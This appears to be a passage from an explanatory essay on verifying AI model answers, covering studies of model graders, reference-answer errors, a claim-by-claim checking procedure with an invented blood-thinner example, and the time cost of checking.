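Krumdick and colleagues tested how well this works by showing a model pairs of answers, one that experts had judged right and one they had judged wrong, and asking it to pick the right one. They also knew which questions the model had answered correctly itself. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the experts, measured as kappa.

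| GPT-4o's own answer to the question | No reference answer | Its own answer as reference | Expert-written reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Wrong | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a reference, GPT-4o agreed with the experts mainly on questions it could answer itself, where a user least needs a grader. Using its own answer as the reference reduced agreement when that answer was wrong, presumably because it graded other answers against its own mistake. An expert-written reference restored most of the agreement, and even the much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could use one to grade better than GPT-4o did without a reference.

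The experts can verify some references instead of writing them all. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, five grading models had an average kappa of 0.69 when given expert-written references and 0.61 when given GPT-4o's answers that experts had verified. The average was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with references that the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

Reference answers can themselves be wrong, which makes checking against them risky. When Krumdick and colleagues reviewed 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for an older test, 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) found an error in an answer key from his own study of financial documents. Because of the error, two models were marked wrong for correct answers, and a third looked perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. His automatic checks missed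 the error, and he found it only because the result looked implausible.

The models that Krumdick and colleagues tested are old. Newer models can answer more of these questions and can probably grade more of them well, but they may still grade poorly on questions they cannot answer. Krumdick and colleagues also left out the 14 percent of answers on which the experts reached no verdict, so agreement on real work would probably be lower.

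Other studies disagree about how far to trust model graders, partly because they tested different tasks:

- In *LEXam*, a group of models graded law exam answers about as well as each of the three experts, judged by how close it came to the other two.
- In *ICBCBench* (2026), model graders using expert-written criteria for financial reports agreed with experts in 72.9 percent of pairwise comparisons, more often than the experts agreed with each other.
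- *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) found that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualification exam differed substantially from those of the human examiners.
- *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) used questions about culture. Agreement between models and people reached 88 percent of the level between people when they judged task quality, but only 58 and 66 percent on two more subjective criteria.

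Matching the experts is also a weak test when their own grades differ by two points out of ten. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2025) compared 11 models with human graders on 20 datasets and found that agreement varied widely between tasks. It recommends testing a model grader against people before using it.

Such a test should report separately how often the grader passes wrong answers and how often it fails right ones. In *Beyond Case Law*, the model grader agreed with human raters on 88.3 percent of answers. It passed only about 3 percent of the wrong answers but failed 15 percent of the right ones. A grader like that is suitable for protecting users from false claims, but it would create a lot of unnecessary work.

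Model graders also cannot fully replace experts when an organization wants to measure a new model's accuracy. Statistical methods can use a few expert judgments to correct many judgments from a model. But *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* proves that if the grader is no more accurate than the model it grades, no such method can reduce the number of expert judgments needed by more than half.

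### Three verdicts and a procedure

Checking works better if each claim is marked as verified, rejected or unresolved. A claim is verified if it has passed the checks it needs, and rejected if it has failed one. It is unresolved if neither has happened, for instance because the source is behind a paywall or the experts disagree. Without the "unresolved" label, people tend to treat a claim as true because nobody has found anything wrong with it.

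An individual user can follow six steps:

1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Rank them by how much harm each would do if it were false.
3. Starting at the top, choose a check for each claim that could show it to be false and is worth its cost.
4. Write down the source, the date and the result.
5. Mark the claim verified, rejected or unresolved.
6. Before acting on an unresolved claim, ask someone qualified or choose a course of action that would still be acceptable if the claim were false.

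An organization handles the same kinds of claims repeatedly, so it can do much of this in advance. Specialists should write the criteria before they see the model's output. *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a university researcher's post, suggests letting people start the work and then using AI to extend it, so that they don't simply approve its output. The organization should also decide which kinds of claims to check every time and which to sample. It can use a program to answer exact questions, such as whether a quotation appears in a document.

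If the organization trusts answers because several models or samples agree, it first needs to know how many wrong answers pass this check. Zhang and colleagues, who measured consistent errors in financial questions at Vanguard, recommend estimating this on a small set of questions with known answers before using the check in a new field. Finally, a named person should decide what happens to unresolved claims.

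### A question about a blood thinner

Suppose a man asks a chatbot about his father, who takes 10 mg a day of a blood thinner called Tarvexin. The answer below is invented, including both medicines and the trial.

> Your father's kidney function is 38, and the Tarvexin label halves the dose for anyone below 45, so he should take 5 mg a day. Tarvexin is safe with his antibiotic, Colmicin. A 2021 trial found that 5 mg prevents strokes as well as 10 mg does. On the lower dose he has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a stroke for five years. He should switch tonight.

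The son splits the answer into claims and puts the most dangerous ones first.

| Claim | Check | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label halves the dose below 45 | The current official label | The limit is 30 | Rejected |
| Tarvexin is safe with Colmicin | The same label | It does not mention Colmicin | Unresolved |
| The father should switch tonight | The reason given for it | The reason was false, but there may be others | Unresolved |
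| His kidney function is 38 | Last week's laboratory report | 38 | Verified |
| 5 mg works as well as 10 mg in the trial | The published article | It says so, for patients with healthy kidneys | Verified |
| He has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a stroke | None that would settle it | His doctor could compare it with data on similar patients | Unresolved |

The first check takes five minutes and removes the reason for changing the dose. The doctor might still have other reasons to lower it from 10 mg, so the son leaves the dose alone and calls the doctor. He also calls a pharmacist about the antibiotic before the next dose, because a combination can be unsafe even if the label doesn't mention it. The claim about the trial is true, but he can't infer much from it about a patient with poor kidney function. He can leave the prognosis unresolved because none of tonight's decisions depend on it.

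A pharmacy chain that ran this chatbot could use a program to compare every dose rule with the current label and have a pharmacist review every statement about combining medicines. The program would have stopped this answer before the son saw it. Staff could check a random sample of the less dangerous claims each month.

### Whether checking cancels the time saved

The strongest practical objection to this kind of checking is that it takes too long. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) points out that a model may produce a literature review or an analysis within moments, while checking it may require reading the sources or repeating the work, even if the output is sound. If checking takes as long as doing the work, using the model saves no time.

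Some measurements support the objection. GDPval is an OpenAI test of professional tasks, and OpenAI announced that leading models could complete them roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo recalculated the speedup from the test's data. An expert takes an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a finished one, while GPT-5 takes about 4.5 minutes to write a draft. Even if every draft were acceptable, an expert who reviewed them all would be only about 3.6 times faster. If the expert had to redo the 61 percent of drafts that were not rated better than the expert's own work, the speedup would be only 1.12 times. The true figure for GPT-5 probably lies between these limits, because many drafts need repair but not a fresh start.

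Checking times also vary a great deal. The *No Free Labels* dataset records how long each expert judgment took, apparently in seconds. Three experts each judged the same answer about an adjustable-rate mortgage to be correct, but they took 43 seconds, 19 minutes and 46 minutes. An average checking time may therefore be of little use to a firm estimating how long a particular answer will take to check.

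Skipping the check can lose more time than it saves. Lijo reanalyzed an experiment in which consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without the model took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5 percent of the time. Those with GPT-4 and some training in using it took 26.2 minutes and were right 60 percent of the time. Saving 11.5 minutes with that drop in accuracy is worthwhile only if correcting a wrong answer takes less than about 47 minutes.

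Few users need to check everything equally. Ahuja tested six kinds of financial paperwork to measure how much of a model's output a person had to review to keep the remaining errors below 1 percent. When the model gave only its answers, the reviewer couldn't tell which ones to check and had to read them all. When it also cited its sources and stated its confidence, the reviewer could concentrate on the less confident answers and read 49 percent of the output. This kept errors within the limit in 17 of 20 tests. Having the model review its own work lowered the share to 44 percent and kept errors within the limit in 16 of 20 tests, but it took 2.3 times as long as the answers-only version.

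A difference of one test in 20 is weak evidence that self-review is worse than the other setups, although Ahuja presents it as the only one that failed to stay within the limit. His results are stronger evidence that sources and confidence statements are useful, but three failures in 20 are too many when one error is serious. Most of the documents were artificial and cleaner than real ones, so the savings could well be smaller in practice.

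Faster checks also help. In Lijo's calculation, when errors are easier to find, fewer get through and the total effort falls, including the time people later spend on errors they missed. This is another reason to ask the model for the page and exact sentence behind each claim.

Whether an answer is worth checking also depends on what the user would have done without the model. The tenant could not have written the answer about the deposit and would have had to pay a lawyer or give up, so an hour spent checking it may still be worthwhile. A lawyer who has to read all 40 cases in a brief anyway can use the model to save time on finding the cases and writing the draft, but not on the reading.
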